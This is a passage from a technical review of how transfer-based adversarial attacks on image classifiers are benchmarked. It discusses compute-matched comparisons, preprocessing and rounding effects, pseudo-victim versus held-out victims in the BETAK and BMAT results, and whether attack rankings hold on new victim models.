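Wang and colleagues criticize later attacks for losing to an older one, the variance-tuned version of MI-FGSM, but the attacks don't use equal amounts of computation. The variance-tuned version averages 54.6% on the seven undefended victims, while AI-FGTM, one of the later attacks, averages 31.5%. But AI-FGTM computes only one gradient per step, so it uses about a twentieth of the computation. Ordinary MI-FGSM is a fairer comparison because it also computes one gradient per step, and it averages 34.3%. AI-FGTM loses to that as well, so the criticism still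 holds, but the margin is about 3 points instead of 23.

Suya and colleagues argue against comparing attacks by step count at all. An attacker wants the most success within the time available and has no reason to stop at a fixed number of steps, such as ten. In their targeted test against DenseNet201, they compared MIDI-FGSM with SMI-FGSM, which averages gradients over shifted copies of the image. After 100 steps each, SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead. When every attack instead had 30 minutes per batch of images, MIDI-FGSM overtook SMI-FGSM because it runs nearly twice as fast and so completed about twice as many steps. Admix, which blends in other images, took longer to complete 40 steps than MIDI-FGSM took to reach almost 80% success.

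They recommend running attacks until success levels off and using runtime as the common measure. They also recommend harder tests, such as targeted attacks, small budgets and robust victims, because almost every attack gets close to 100% on easy tests, so differences don't show even under fair conditions. Against one robust model, their best and worst attacks were about 30 points apart.

Liu and colleagues, who built BMAT, found instead that plain PGD gained little from running beyond the usual 10 steps. Averaged over their ten victims, its untargeted success rate was 13.4% after 10 steps, 14.1% after 20 and 13.7% after 40. BMAT reached 17.2% when they matched it to 20 steps and 18.6% when they matched it to 40.

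The two results are compatible. Suya's long-running attacks were targeted and used momentum or random alterations, which keep producing new gradients. PGD uses the same surrogate in the same way at every step, so further steps soon add little that transfers to other models. These results don't justify a single step count for all attacks. Researchers can run each attack for the number of steps that works best for it on pseudo-victims, up to a shared time limit, and plot success against time so that readers can apply their own limits.

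Another option is to count backward passes, which compute the gradients. Liu and colleagues do this in a separate comparison. One of the attacks they compare, RAP, searches for perturbations that still work when combined with the most harmful counter-perturbation.

| Attack | Backward passes | Average success (%) | Runtime (s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 8.2 | 2.68 | 3.2 |
| PGD | 40 | 8.0 | 3.15 | 3.2 |
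| RAP | 40 | 5.4 | 3.07 | 3.8 |
| RAP | 400 | 9.7 | 6.91 | 5.5 |
| BETAK | 40 | 12.1 | 6.37 | 22.7 |
| BMAT | 40 | 15.0 | 4.64 | 7.9 |

(PGD's success after ten steps is 8.2% here and 13.4% in the step-count test, so the figures from one can't be set beside those from the other.)

Forty passes of BMAT clearly took longer than forty of PGD. The 30 extra passes in the second row added 0.47 seconds, or about 0.016 seconds each, which implies that some 2.5 seconds of every run is fixed overhead. If the overhead is the same for all the attacks, BMAT's run took as long as a PGD run of roughly 135 passes, and BETAK's as long as one of roughly 245, though these are only rough estimates. In the step-count test, BMAT used three rounds of ten inner steps and then ten final steps, and was matched with 40 steps of PGD. That count omits BMAT's outer update, which uses second derivatives and seems to explain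 the difference in time.

BMAT would probably still beat PGD at equal runtime, since PGD gains so little from extra steps. RAP also trails BMAT, even with ten times the passes and more runtime. A harder test would be an attack that can make use of the extra time, such as DI-MI, the momentum attack with random resizing. In Liu's measurements, DI-MI takes 0.35 seconds per image and the fast single-surrogate version of BMAT takes 1.49, so DI-MI could average about four resized copies at every step in the same time. The published comparison doesn't include this, but Wang's results suggest it could matter. DI averages 50.9% on the seven undefended victims, while DEM, which averages over several resized copies, reaches 76.4%. DEM also uses a different range of sizes, so averaging may not explain the whole increase.

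None of these measures is enough alone. Gradient counts are the same on any computer but don't reflect that some gradients take more computation than others. Runtime includes every step but depends on the hardware and the quality of the code, as Suya's group acknowledges. Memory use matters because an attacker without enough memory can't run the method, and BETAK needs about seven times as much as PGD. Wang and colleagues ask future papers to report the computing resources used, although their tables list only success rates. A paper could give all three figures, plus the resources used for any one-off step such as training a generator or fine-tuning the surrogate.

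### What happens to the image on the way to the victim

In many papers, adversarial images go straight into the victim model or are only resized first. Standard preprocessing for ResNet-50 resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels and then crops it to the central 224 by 224. The crop removes almost a quarter of the image, along with the perturbation there, and the resizing blends neighbouring pixel values in the rest.

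When Li and colleagues restored this processing, average accuracy rose and the attack success rate fell from 13.8% to 12.2%, a loss of about one success in eight. A paper that leaves out the processing therefore starts with a 1.6-point advantage over one that restores it. Li's group saw the same effect with other surrogates and attacks. They suggest that attackers resize images to the surrogate's default size without cropping them.

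The two big benchmarks differ in how they preprocess images. Wang and colleagues resize every image to 224 by 224 and don't describe restoring each victim model's own preprocessing, so their success rates may be slightly higher than the attacks would achieve on deployed systems. Comparisons within their tables are more reliable because every attack is tested with the same preprocessing.

During an attack, software stores pixel values as decimals, but an ordinary image file holds only whole numbers from 0 to 255. An attack tested on the decimals may rely on changes too fine to save. Wang's group recommends saving the images as PNG or JPG files before testing them, but did not measure how much difference this makes. Rounding changes a pixel value by at most 0.5, which is about 3% of a 16/255 budget but 12.5% of a 4/255 budget, so the check matters most in the small-budget tests that several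 groups now favor.

PNG is the better format for the main result because it stores the rounded values exactly. JPG compression discards fine detail, which can remove part of the perturbation, and it can also push pixel values beyond the budget. A JPG test is still useful as a separate condition, with the compression quality stated, because many real services receive JPG files.

### Comparing within categories

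Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, advised researchers to sort attacks by technique and compare each attack with others in the same category. Wang and colleagues repeat the advice with six categories of their own. They recommend this because attacks from different categories can often be combined. For example, an attacker can use SGM together with random resizing, so it is more useful to know whether SGM still helps once resizing is in place than to know which of the two is stronger.

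*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, a later version of Zhao's study, reports that DI, an early attack based on random resizing and padding, beat all the later attacks in its category when their settings were matched. Wang's figures seem to contradict this, since Admix averages 61.1% on the seven undefended victims and DI averages 50.9%. Unequal computing is a likely cause, because Admix normally averages several altered copies per step, while DI uses one. When Li and colleagues limited every method to one copy per step, adding Admix to their best combination, which already included DI, weakened the attack, raising the victims' average accuracy from 42.4% to 44.1%.

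Categories also have a weakness, because researchers have to decide where each attack belongs. Li's group puts VT, IR and TAIG under gradient computation, while Wang's group puts VT with the gradient-based attacks and IR and TAIG with the attacks that change the objective. The baselines that beat all three are input augmentations, so neither grouping would have led anyone to them. It seems better to identify what the new attack does at each step, and then to build as a baseline the simplest attack that does the same things without the new idea.

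Some comparisons should cross categories of attack, because an attacker choosing a method doesn't care which category it belongs to. With a ResNet-152 surrogate, Li and colleagues compared attacks that use trained generators with their stronger back-end. The best generator left the victims with 52.9% accuracy, and the back-end left them with 31.1%. The two are alternatives because a generator produces the whole perturbation in one pass and can't easily use the back-end. Once trained, however, the generator needs much less computation per image, so an attacker with millions of images might accept its lower success rate.

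### Should researchers tune the victims too?

A further objection comes from research on attacks against graph neural networks, which predict a label for each node in a network, such as each scientific paper in a citation network. An attacker adds or removes a few links to make the model mislabel a chosen node. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) retested seven attacks in more than 453,000 experiments and found that an attack's apparent performance could change completely depending on how the victim was trained and which nodes the researcher attacked.

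They argue that many papers attack victims nobody would deploy, because the researchers trained them with fixed or convenient settings. In their procedure, every victim and surrogate goes through ordinary model selection before any attack begins. They split the data at random five times, try the same range of settings for victims and surrogates on each split, and keep the settings with the best accuracy on clean validation data.

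For most tests on ImageNet, this has already happened, because the victims are public models whose developers tuned them for accuracy. Wang's advice to use the newer ResNet weights is the closest equivalent, since the older weights are no longer as good as the architecture allows. The argument applies fully when researchers train their own victims, as they often do on CIFAR-10, for specialised tasks, or when they need robust models. A badly trained victim may be easier or harder to fool than a good one, and readers can't tell which unless the paper gives the victim's clean accuracy and explains how the researchers chose its settings.

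The tuning has to use clean data only, as Ngo's group insists, because a researcher who adjusts a victim after seeing how attacks perform on it is choosing the result. The shared range of settings is harder to defend for transfer attacks on images. It treats all the attacks equally, but it also tends to make the victims resemble the surrogates, and a held-out victim is supposed to be unfamiliar. Giving the victims the same tuning effort over a different range would be better.

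The group's other recommendations carry over more easily. One is to compare against a deliberately simple attack that picks links using only the nodes' degree (their number of links) and features, without a surrogate. On the Cora citation data, when each attack could make one change, the simple attack fooled an ordinary victim on 13.2% of nodes, against 32.1% for the best attack. On a defended victim, the rates were 6.3% and 8.4%, with standard deviations of about 4 points, so the elaborate attacks had hardly any measurable advantage. For images, the equivalent is to include random noise and one-step FGSM in the table, especially for robust victims, where most success rates are low.

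Ngo and colleagues also object to the usual choice of target nodes. Many papers pick 40 nodes, half at random and half for having an especially large or small margin, which is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. This tends to leave out nodes with many links, which are harder to attack, so attacks look stronger than they are. Their 50 targets include the ten correctly classified nodes with the most links.

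An image is easier to attack if the victim model classifies it correctly by only a small margin. Success rates can therefore differ between two papers that use the same models and budget, because one paper's test images are easier. To prevent this, Li and colleagues published the file names of their 5,000 test images so that others can attack the same ones.

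## Reading a published table by role

The BETAK paper by Liu and colleagues is good to practise on because it marks the two pseudo-victims with asterisks in its results table and also reports the results of using each one alone. A reader can therefore sort the success rates by role and work out how much of the reported gain remains on models whose gradients the attack never used.

### BETAK's gains, sorted

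In BETAK's pseudo-victim ablation, the surrogate is ResNet-50, the base attack is PGD and the budget is 8/255. The test set is 5,000 ImageNet images that every victim classifies correctly. The strongest baseline is BPA, from *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (2023). The surrogate's ReLU and max-pooling layers set part of the gradient to zero as it flows back towards the image. BPA replaces their derivatives with smoother ones, so less of the gradient is lost.

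The table gives BPA's success rate on each victim, followed by the points BETAK adds when it learns its starting perturbation from Inception-v3, from Inception-ResNet-v2 (IncRes-v2), or from both. A dagger marks a gain on a model that was a pseudo-victim in that run. The three robust victims are adversarially trained versions of the same two architectures.

| Victim | BPA (%) | Gain, Inception-v3 | Gain, IncRes-v2 | Gain, both |
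|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 35.36 | 14.72† | 11.28 | 17.98† |
| IncRes-v2 | 30.12 | 6.84 | 18.54† | 14.96† |
| DenseNet | 70.70 | 1.86 | 3.88 | 3.98 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 68.90 | 4.34 | 5.54 | 5.64 |
| PNASNet | 32.52 | 4.14 | 9.42 | 9.96 |
| SENet | 42.02 | 3.94 | 7.40 | 7.92 |
| Robust Inception-v3 (ens3) | 22.72 | 4.12 | 7.36 | 8.08 |
| Robust Inception-v3 (ens4) | 19.28 | 2.50 | 4.90 | 5.62 |
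| Robust IncRes-v2 (ens) | 12.40 | 1.68 | 4.42 | 5.20 |
| Mean, pseudo-victims | | 14.72 | 18.54 | 16.47 |
| Mean, held-out victims | | 3.68 | 6.78 | 6.63 |
| Mean, all nine | | 4.90 | 8.08 | 8.82 |

With Inception-v3 as the only pseudo-victim, BETAK gains 14.72 points on that model and an average of 3.68 on the other eight, about a quarter as much. With only IncRes-v2, it gains 18.54 points on that model and an average of 6.78 on the other eight. With both as pseudo-victims, it gains an average of 16.47 points on those two and 6.63 on the other seven. Averaging all nine models in the last column, which reports this third setting, gives 8.82 points, a third more than the gain on the held-out models.

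BETAK helps on models it didn't use. All 23 held-out gains in the ablation are positive, and the smallest is 1.68 points. If the attack had only fitted its pseudo-victims, the held-out gains would be scattered around zero.

The held-out means are easy to misread, because each covers a different set of models. On the seven models held out in all three columns, the means are 3.23, 6.13 and 6.63, so adding Inception-v3 to IncRes-v2 as a pseudo-victim raises the mean gain by half a point. The full held-out mean falls slightly, from 6.78 to 6.63, because the 6.78 includes the gain of 11.28 on Inception-v3, which is no longer held out once it becomes a pseudo-victim.

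Success on IncRes-v2 falls from 48.66% when the attack uses IncRes-v2 alone to 45.08% when it uses both models, so Liu and colleagues aren't quite right that using both gives better results on all nine victims. The drop is probably because the attack then maximises the average of two losses, only one of which comes from IncRes-v2.

Calling a model "held out" here means that BETAK did not use that model's gradients. The seven models may still have influenced BETAK, because the BPA paper chose which ReLU layers to modify after comparing success rates on all nine victims. If BETAK builds on BPA, as the layout of the ablation suggests, it inherits that choice.

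### Swapping the roles

A pseudo-victim gains about 11 points more than the other models on average, but its role may not explain all of that. Inception-v3 might have more room for improvement than DenseNet, which BPA already fools on 70.70% of images. A better comparison keeps the victim fixed and changes its role, which the ablation allows for two models. Inception-v3 gains 14.72 points as the pseudo-victim and 11.28 when IncRes-v2 is the pseudo-victim instead. IncRes-v2 gains 18.54 points as the pseudo-victim and 6.84 when Inception-v3 is.

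The attack's score on Inception-v3 therefore drops by 3.44 points when that model is no longer the pseudo-victim, and its score on IncRes-v2 drops by 11.70. The drops differ so much partly because IncRes-v2 is the more useful pseudo-victim in general. Replacing Inception-v3 with IncRes-v2 offsets some of the first drop, while the reverse swap adds to the second.

A simple model separates these effects. Let $g(p,v)$ be the gain on victim $v$ when $p$ is the pseudo-victim, and suppose that

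$$g(p,v) = \mu + a_p + b_v + h\,\mathbb{1}(p=v)$$

Here $\mu$ is a common level, $a_p$ is how useful $p$ is as a pseudo-victim on any victim, and $b_v$ is how easily an attack gains on $v$. The last term, $h$, is the bonus for being tested on the pseudo-victim itself. With Inception-v3 as model 1 and IncRes-v2 as model 2,

$$h = \frac{g(1,1)+g(2,2)-g(1,2)-g(2,1)}{2} = \frac{14.72+18.54-6.84-11.28}{2} = 7.57$$

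Each $a$ and each $b$ appears in this sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so differences in victim difficulty and pseudo-victim usefulness cancel. Statisticians call this kind of contrast an interaction. BPA's success rates cancel for the same reason, so the 7.57 would be the same with any other baseline.

On the remaining seven victims, IncRes-v2 beats Inception-v3 as a pseudo-victim by an average of 2.91 points, a rough estimate of how much more useful it is in that role. Correcting for this changes the two gaps from 3.44 and 11.70 points to 6.35 and 8.79. Both models therefore seem to get a bonus of similar size, and the 7.57 is the average of the two.

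The bonus of 7.57 points accounts for about two-thirds of the raw gap between pseudo-victims and held-out models, which averages 11.40 points over the two single-model runs. The rest comes from differences between the victims, including how closely they are related to the pseudo-victim. Ceilings hardly affect the role swap, because all four success rates lie between 37% and 50%. The choice of images also matters little, adding a standard error of only about 0.7 points to the bonus. That standard error applies only to these two models, and another pair could give a quite different bonus.

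The calculation can't remove effects specific to a pair of models. Inception-v3 and IncRes-v2 are closely related, and each gains nearly twice as much from the other as the seven remaining victims do on average. The 7.57 points therefore measure the advantage of having the exact model over having a closely related one. That advantage would probably be larger for two unrelated models.

### The gap depends on the base attack

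Liu and colleagues also ran BETAK with four other base attacks, using both pseudo-victims with each. VMI-FGSM is the variance-tuned momentum attack, ILA is the intermediate-layer attack, and SSA is an attack on copies of the image with altered frequency spectra. The table gives BETAK's mean gain over BPA, in points.

| Base attack | Two pseudo-victims | Seven held-out victims |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16.47 | 6.63 |
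| MI-FGSM | 8.37 | 3.21 |
| VMI-FGSM | 4.82 | 1.27 |
| ILA | 8.30 | 2.38 |
| SSA | 10.73 | 9.12 |

All 35 held-out gains are positive, although the smallest is 0.10 points, or five images out of 5,000. BETAK also beats BPA by 0.6 to 12.5 points in all ten tests against defences such as JPEG compression.

With SSA, the gap between the roles nearly disappears. PNASNet gains 14.86 points, more than either pseudo-victim, even though BETAK never uses its gradients. This is possibly because the SSA baseline is unusually weak there, which leaves more room for improvement. BPA fools PNASNet on 39.38% of images with SSA, compared with 44.70% with MI-FGSM. The fall in gain from pseudo-victims to held-out models is large with PGD and small with SSA, so a paper that tested only one of these attacks would have reported a result specific to that attack.

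How reliable the smaller gains are depends on where the baseline figures came from. Every untargeted baseline figure in the BETAK table matches *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* to the second decimal, although both papers describe choosing 5,000 images at random. Either the two groups used the same images, or the BETAK paper reprints the earlier results. If BETAK's own results come from different images, chance alone gives each victim's gain a standard error of up to 1 point. That matters for VMI-FGSM's average gain of 1.27 points, but hardly for a gain of 15.

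The targeted results have a more serious problem, because the BETAK paper again repeats the published figures for the other baselines, but its BPA figures are mostly lower than those in BPA's own paper. With PGD, BETAK scores higher than the BPA figures in the BETAK paper on all nine victims. The figures in BPA's own paper are higher than BETAK's on eight of the nine, for example 8.76% against 7.66% on Inception-v3. The budgets may also differ, since BETAK's paper states 16/255 for targeted attacks and BPA's states 8/255, but a larger budget should have helped BETAK. The lower figures might come from an earlier draft of the BPA paper. Whatever the reason, the targeted table is weak evidence that BETAK improves on BPA for any role.

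### Points and percentages

BETAK's abstract reports a 53.41% increase in attack success against the robust IncRes-v2. This is a relative increase from the SSA results, where success rises from 18.20% to 27.92%. The difference is 9.72 percentage points, or 486 more images out of 5,000, and 9.72 divided by 18.20 is 53.41%. A reader who sees only the abstract could easily think the attack now fools this model more than half the time.

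The abstract's example is the largest relative increase among the 45 untargeted comparisons with BPA. Three other gains on held-out victims are larger when measured in points. The example does come from a held-out victim, but that victim has the same architecture as one of the pseudo-victims.

The other two robust victims also share an architecture with a pseudo-victim, so it helps to separate all three from the four ordinary held-out models. The table does this for PGD with both pseudo-victims.

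| Measure | Three robust victims | Four ordinary held-out victims |
|---|---|---|
| BPA's average success (%) | 18.13 | 53.54 |
| BETAK's gain in points | 6.30 | 6.88 |
| Gain relative to BPA's success (%) | 35 | 13 |
| Gain relative to BPA's failures (%) | 8 | 15 |

Success rates rise by slightly fewer percentage points on the robust victims than on the others. As a share of BPA's success rate, the gain is almost three times as large on the robust victims, because BPA rarely fools them. As a share of the images BPA failed on, it is about half as large. A reader could therefore cite one row to argue that shared architecture inflates the results and another to argue that it doesn't.

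The role swap gives better evidence here, because it compares the same robust victims under different pseudo-victims. With Inception-v3 as the pseudo-victim, its two robust versions gain 3.31 points on average and the robust IncRes-v2 gains 1.68. With IncRes-v2 as the pseudo-victim, the gains are 6.13 and 4.42. Applying the same formula gives a bonus for matching architecture of

$$\frac{3.31+4.42-1.68-6.13}{2} = -0.04$$

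points, which is practically zero. The bonus of 7.57 points therefore seems to depend on the pseudo-victim's exact weights or its ordinary training, and not just on its architecture. The test can't rule out a benefit that the whole Inception group shares, because both pseudo-victims belong to that group.

BMAT's paper also mixes up two ways of averaging. In the test where the pseudo-victim is a Bayesian copy of the surrogate, Liu and colleagues report that BMAT improves PGD's average success rate by 30.17%. That average rises from 13.37% to 18.88%, which is 5.51 points or a relative increase of 41%. The 30.17% is the average of the percentage increases for each of the ten victims.

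Here the relative figure makes the attack look weaker than the average does, but the average depends heavily on one victim. Success on MobileNet rises from 36.58% to 63.16%, which accounts for almost half of the total gain in points. Without MobileNet, the average gain is 3.17 points. The Bayesian attack alone fools MobileNet on 57.22% of images, so most of the rise probably comes from the Bayesian model and not from BMAT's optimisation.

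### BMAT with different pseudo-victims

The main classification table for BMAT leaves out Inception-v3, the pseudo-victim, so its averages include no results from a model that guided the attack. This improves on BETAK's table, where readers have to remove the starred columns themselves. But four of the ten remaining victims, IncRes-v2 and the three robust models, are related to Inception-v3.

Whether those relatives gain more than unfamiliar models again depends on the base attack. In Liu and colleagues' results, adding BMAT to PGD gives the three robust relatives and the three transformers the same average gain, 3.15 points. Adding it to MI-FGSM gives the robust relatives 8.03 points and the transformers 4.53. The larger gain could come from the relatives' connection to the pseudo-victim, or simply from their being convolutional networks like the surrogate.

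The paper's segmentation ablation varies the pseudo-victim. The surrogate is DLV3-R50, a convolutional network, and the images come from Cityscapes. The scores are mIoU, so a lower score means a stronger attack. Segformer and Setr are transformers, and a dagger again marks the pseudo-victim.

| Pseudo-victim | FCN | PSP-R50 | Five other convolutional victims | Segformer | Setr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
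| FCN | 2.74† | 1.97 | 3.02 | 29.92 | 45.50 |
| PSP-R50 | 2.67 | 1.77† | 2.36 | 31.01 | 45.37 |
| Segformer | 3.51 | 2.21 | 3.35 | 12.32† | 41.86 |

Changing the pseudo-victim from FCN to Segformer cuts Segformer's score by 17.60 points, from 29.92 to 12.32. Setr's score falls by only 3.64, from 45.50 to 41.86. Guiding the attack with one transformer helps a little against another, but most of the improvement is on the model that supplied the gradients. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger pseudo-victim shifts transferability towards its own family. This holds for these figures, provided Segformer's score isn't taken as typical of the family.

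The change weakens the attack only slightly on the five other convolutional victims, whose average score rises from 3.02 to 3.35. Averaged over all nine victims regardless of role, the score falls by 2.07 points when Segformer replaces FCN, but almost all of this apparent improvement comes from the two models that changed roles. On the seven victims held out in both runs, the average falls by 0.25.

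A role swap between FCN and Segformer gives a bonus of 9.2 points, but this number isn't very useful here because it averages a bonus of 17.60 for Segformer with one of 0.77 for FCN. FCN's score was already below 4 in both runs, so it had almost no room to fall, and the additive model doesn't fit. FCN even scores slightly lower when PSP-R50 guides the attack than when FCN does. A role swap is informative only when both models' scores are far enough from the floor or ceiling for a bonus to show.

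The paper's main segmentation table also includes a useful baseline for the ablation, a plain momentum attack from the same surrogate with no pseudo-victim. This attack leaves Setr at 43.38, lower than the 45.50 for BMAT with FCN. If the ablation uses the same momentum back-end, adding FCN, a convolutional pseudo-victim, made the attack on this held-out transformer slightly worse. BMAT beats the momentum attack on Setr by 1.52 points with Segformer as the pseudo-victim, and by 0.77 with GCNet, the convolutional pseudo-victim in the main experiments.

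### A results table arranged by role

Wang and colleagues say they built their own benchmark because there was no standard one. A shared benchmark would still need a way to show each model's role, because roles change from one attack to the next. Authors can show these roles without new experiments by grouping the victims in the results table by role.

The template below uses BETAK's SSA results as an example. Each group has its own mean, and the held-out mean excludes the pseudo-victims. The surrogate has its own row because success there shows whether the attack worked at all on the model that produced it. An untested group keeps its row so that readers can see the gap. Here, the victims included no transformers.

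The table should give both success rates beside the gain in points, because readers can calculate a relative increase from the two rates but can't recover the rates from a percentage. The caption should give the surrogate's exact weights, the budget, the number of images, the base attack, the source of any copied baseline, and whether the authors used each pseudo-victim for gradients or only to choose settings. If an attack uses a pseudo-victim's gradients, the table also needs a column for a baseline with access to the same models.

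A paper that tests more than one pseudo-victim should include the full grid of pseudo-victims and victims, as BETAK does, because the role swap requires all four numbers. It should also compare the pseudo-victim choices on the victims that stay held out throughout. The abstract can then give the held-out mean, which in this example rises from 46.00% to 55.12%.

| Role | Victim | BPA (%) | BETAK (%) | Gain (points) |
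|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | not reported | not reported | – |
| Pseudo-victim | Inception-v3 | 51.36 | 64.38 | 13.02 |
| Pseudo-victim | IncRes-v2 | 44.70 | 53.14 | 8.44 |
| | *Mean of two* | 48.03 | 58.76 | 10.73 |
| Held out, near and robust | Robust Inception-v3 (ens3) | 32.10 | 41.52 | 9.42 |
| Held out, near and robust | Robust Inception-v3 (ens4) | 26.44 | 36.08 | 9.64 |
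| Held out, near and robust | Robust IncRes-v2 (ens) | 18.20 | 27.92 | 9.72 |
| | *Mean of three* | 25.58 | 35.17 | 9.59 |
| Held out, other convolutional | DenseNet | 76.24 | 83.24 | 7.00 |
| Held out, other convolutional | MobileNet-v2 | 79.66 | 82.92 | 3.26 |
| Held out, other convolutional | PNASNet | 39.38 | 54.24 | 14.86 |
| Held out, other convolutional | SENet | 50.00 | 59.92 | 9.92 |
| | *Mean of four* | 61.32 | 70.08 | 8.76 |
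| Held out, far | Transformers | not tested | not tested | – |
| All held out | *Mean of seven* | 46.00 | 55.12 | 9.12 |
| All held out | *Lowest success rate* | 18.20 | 27.92 | 9.72 |

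## Whether attack rankings survive on new models

BETAK still beat its baseline on held-out victims, but by a smaller margin. A researcher choosing between several attacks also needs to know whether the one that does best on the tuning models will still do best on new ones. Li and colleagues have the most direct evidence because they ran the same attacks with the same settings on both groups. In TA-Bench, they tested the adversarial examples made on each surrogate against the nine other tuning models and then against 15 new victims. The scores are the victims' average accuracy, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

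### Smaller gains, almost the same order

Four of the attacks in TA-Bench change the surrogate before the attack. RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate, and DRA fine-tunes an ordinary one so that attacks push images away from the clean data. LGV keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate and attacks the copies saved along the way. MoreBayesian attacks random variations of a fine-tuned surrogate. The table gives the results from ResNet-50 at 8/255, with gains in points over the baseline with the same back-end.

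| Back-end | Attack | Accuracy, tuning models (%) | Accuracy, new victims (%) | Gain, tuning models | Gain, new victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Baseline | 87.79 | 89.95 | – | – |
| I-FGSM | RFA | 47.49 | 63.93 | 40.30 | 26.02 |
| I-FGSM | DRA | 48.55 | 65.76 | 39.24 | 24.19 |
| I-FGSM | MoreBayesian | 63.40 | 68.18 | 24.39 | 21.77 |
| I-FGSM | LGV | 74.84 | 78.37 | 12.95 | 11.58 |
| Stronger | Baseline | 35.70 | 52.38 | – | – |
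| Stronger | MoreBayesian | 27.09 | 47.13 | 8.61 | 5.25 |
| Stronger | LGV | 31.82 | 50.79 | 3.88 | 1.59 |
| Stronger | RFA | 43.00 | 62.08 | −7.30 | −9.70 |
| Stronger | DRA | 51.10 | 68.80 | −15.40 | −16.42 |

With either back-end, the attacks rank in the same order on the new victims as on the tuning models, but the gaps between them change a lot. With I-FGSM, RFA loses more than a third of its gain and MoreBayesian loses only about a tenth, so RFA's lead over MoreBayesian shrinks from 15.9 points to 4.3. With the stronger back-end, MoreBayesian keeps about 60% of its gain and LGV keeps about 40%. LGV's remaining gain is 1.59 points, small enough that a different set of 15 victims might erase it.

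Spearman's rank correlation measures how well an order survives:

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attacks and $d_i$ is the difference between attack $i$'s ranks on the two groups. An $r_s$ of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. For the 15 entries in Li's I-FGSM results from ResNet-50 (14 attacks and the baseline), $r_s$ is 0.99. Only two pairs of adjacent entries swap places.

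In both pairs of attacks that swap places, the two attacks were less than a point apart on the tuning models. With the stronger back-end, SGM overtakes LGV, which had led it by 0.15 points. ILA++, averaged over all ten surrogates, goes from 0.9 points better than the stronger baseline to 0.3 points worse. A lead of less than a point on the tuning models is therefore very weak evidence that an attack will do better on new victims.

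### How the leading attack lost its place

SE, which treats a transformer's blocks as separate classifiers, was the strongest attack on the tuning models. With DeiT-B as the surrogate, it reduced their accuracy to 18.61%, compared with 18.81% for LinBP on ConvNeXt-B. On the new victims, LinBP was the strongest, reducing accuracy to 30.81%, while SE fell to fifth place at 36.42%. SGM on Swin-B was 5.7 points behind SE on the tuning models but 4.5 points ahead of it on the new victims.

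The original lead of 0.20 points is almost no evidence that one attack is better than the other. Each surrogate attacked the nine other tuning models, so SE's victims included ConvNeXt-B and LinBP's included DeiT-B. The two averages share only eight victims, and a difference of 1.8 points on the ninth would produce the whole lead. The second comparison is fairer as well as more independent because every surrogate attacks the same 15 new victims.

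The results also don't show that LinBP is a better method than SE. On the new victims, SE still adds slightly more to its surrogate's baseline (12.4 points, down from 18.0) than LinBP does (11.7, down from 14.8). Without either method, the stronger back-end loses 12.3 points on the new victims with DeiT-B as the surrogate, but only 8.8 with ConvNeXt-B. Of the 5.8-point swing between the two combinations, 3.4 points come from the surrogates and 2.4 from the methods.

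The baseline results show that the ranking of surrogates can reverse on new models. With the stronger back-end, ResNet-50 beats Swin-B by 9.5 points on the tuning models but loses to it by 3.7 points on the new victims. The new victims probably favour the Swin-B surrogate because they include eight transformers, one of them a large second-generation Swin.

Li and colleagues report that their other main conclusions hold. For example, NAA is still the best gradient method on I-FGSM, and MoreBayesian is still the best way to modify ResNet-50 for the stronger back-end. They attribute SE's fall to a "slight distribution shift" in the victims. That is surely right in a broad sense, but the published averages don't show which of the 15 victims were responsible.

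### Did the stronger back-end overfit?

Li's group chose the stronger back-end using the tuning models, and it is much weaker against the new victims. With ResNet-50 as the source model, victim accuracy rises by 16.7 points, from 35.70% on the tuning models to 52.38% on the new victims. With plain I-FGSM, which nobody selected for these models, it rises by only 2.2 points. This looks like overfitting to the tuning models, but there are other explanations.

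The new victims may be harder to attack. Nine of the 15 are large versions of their designs, while most of the tuning models are medium-sized. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* that larger transformers are harder to fool. Their momentum attack from ResNet-50 fooled ViT-S on 10.1% of images, ViT-B on 6.2% and ViT-L on 2.8%.

I-FGSM also had little room to drop, because it fooled the tuning models on only 12.2% of images. It could not have lost 16.7 points, as the stronger back-end did, on any victims. The losses are much closer as a share of each attack's own success, at 18% for I-FGSM and 26% for the stronger back-end. Measured by the odds of success, I-FGSM loses a fifth and the stronger back-end loses half. The stronger back-end loses more on all three scales, but how much more depends heavily on the scale.

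The losses vary widely between surrogates too. On the new victims, the stronger back-end loses 2.5 points with EfficientNetV2-M as the surrogate and 20.8 with MLP-Mixer-B. Because the back-end is the same in both cases, its overfitting can't fully explain the losses, and the match between surrogate and victims must matter a great deal.

A direct test would run the rejected back-ends on the new victims, but Li reports only the winner and plain I-FGSM on them. If the winner's lead over the rejected back-ends disappeared there, the selection would be the cause. The search results suggest that the choice was a compromise, because adding randomly scaled images to the winning combination strengthens it by 9.0 points when the surrogate is EfficientNetV2-M and weakens it by 7.2 points when the surrogate is ResNet-50.

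### Robust victims reverse the order

Attack rankings in TA-Bench change most when the kind of victim changes. On the three robust victims, with the stronger back-end and ResNet-50, accuracy is 86.4% under RFA, 88.3% under DRA, 93.0% under MoreBayesian, 93.3% under LGV and 94.2% under the baseline. RFA and DRA rank first and second here, though both did worse than the baseline on ordinary victims, old and new. Li and colleagues attribute RFA's success to the adversarial training that its surrogate shares with the victims.

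The top-ranked attack can also change when the victim models stay the same. If the attacker limits the perturbation's overall size instead of the change to each pixel value, PNA on DeiT-B ranks first on the tuning models, leaving them with 29.3% accuracy, and LinBP on ConvNeXt-B is again second, with 30.9%. PNA blocks the gradients that flow through a transformer's attention.

### Twelve attacks on four kinds of network

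Yu and colleagues tested 12 published attacks on 18 models, which were convolutional networks, vision transformers, spiking networks and dynamic networks. The units in a spiking network send discrete pulses over time, and Yu's group made its spiking networks by converting ordinary convolutional networks. The dynamic networks first process a shrunken copy of the image, then process selected patches only if confidence in the prediction is still low. Each attack ran for 40 steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

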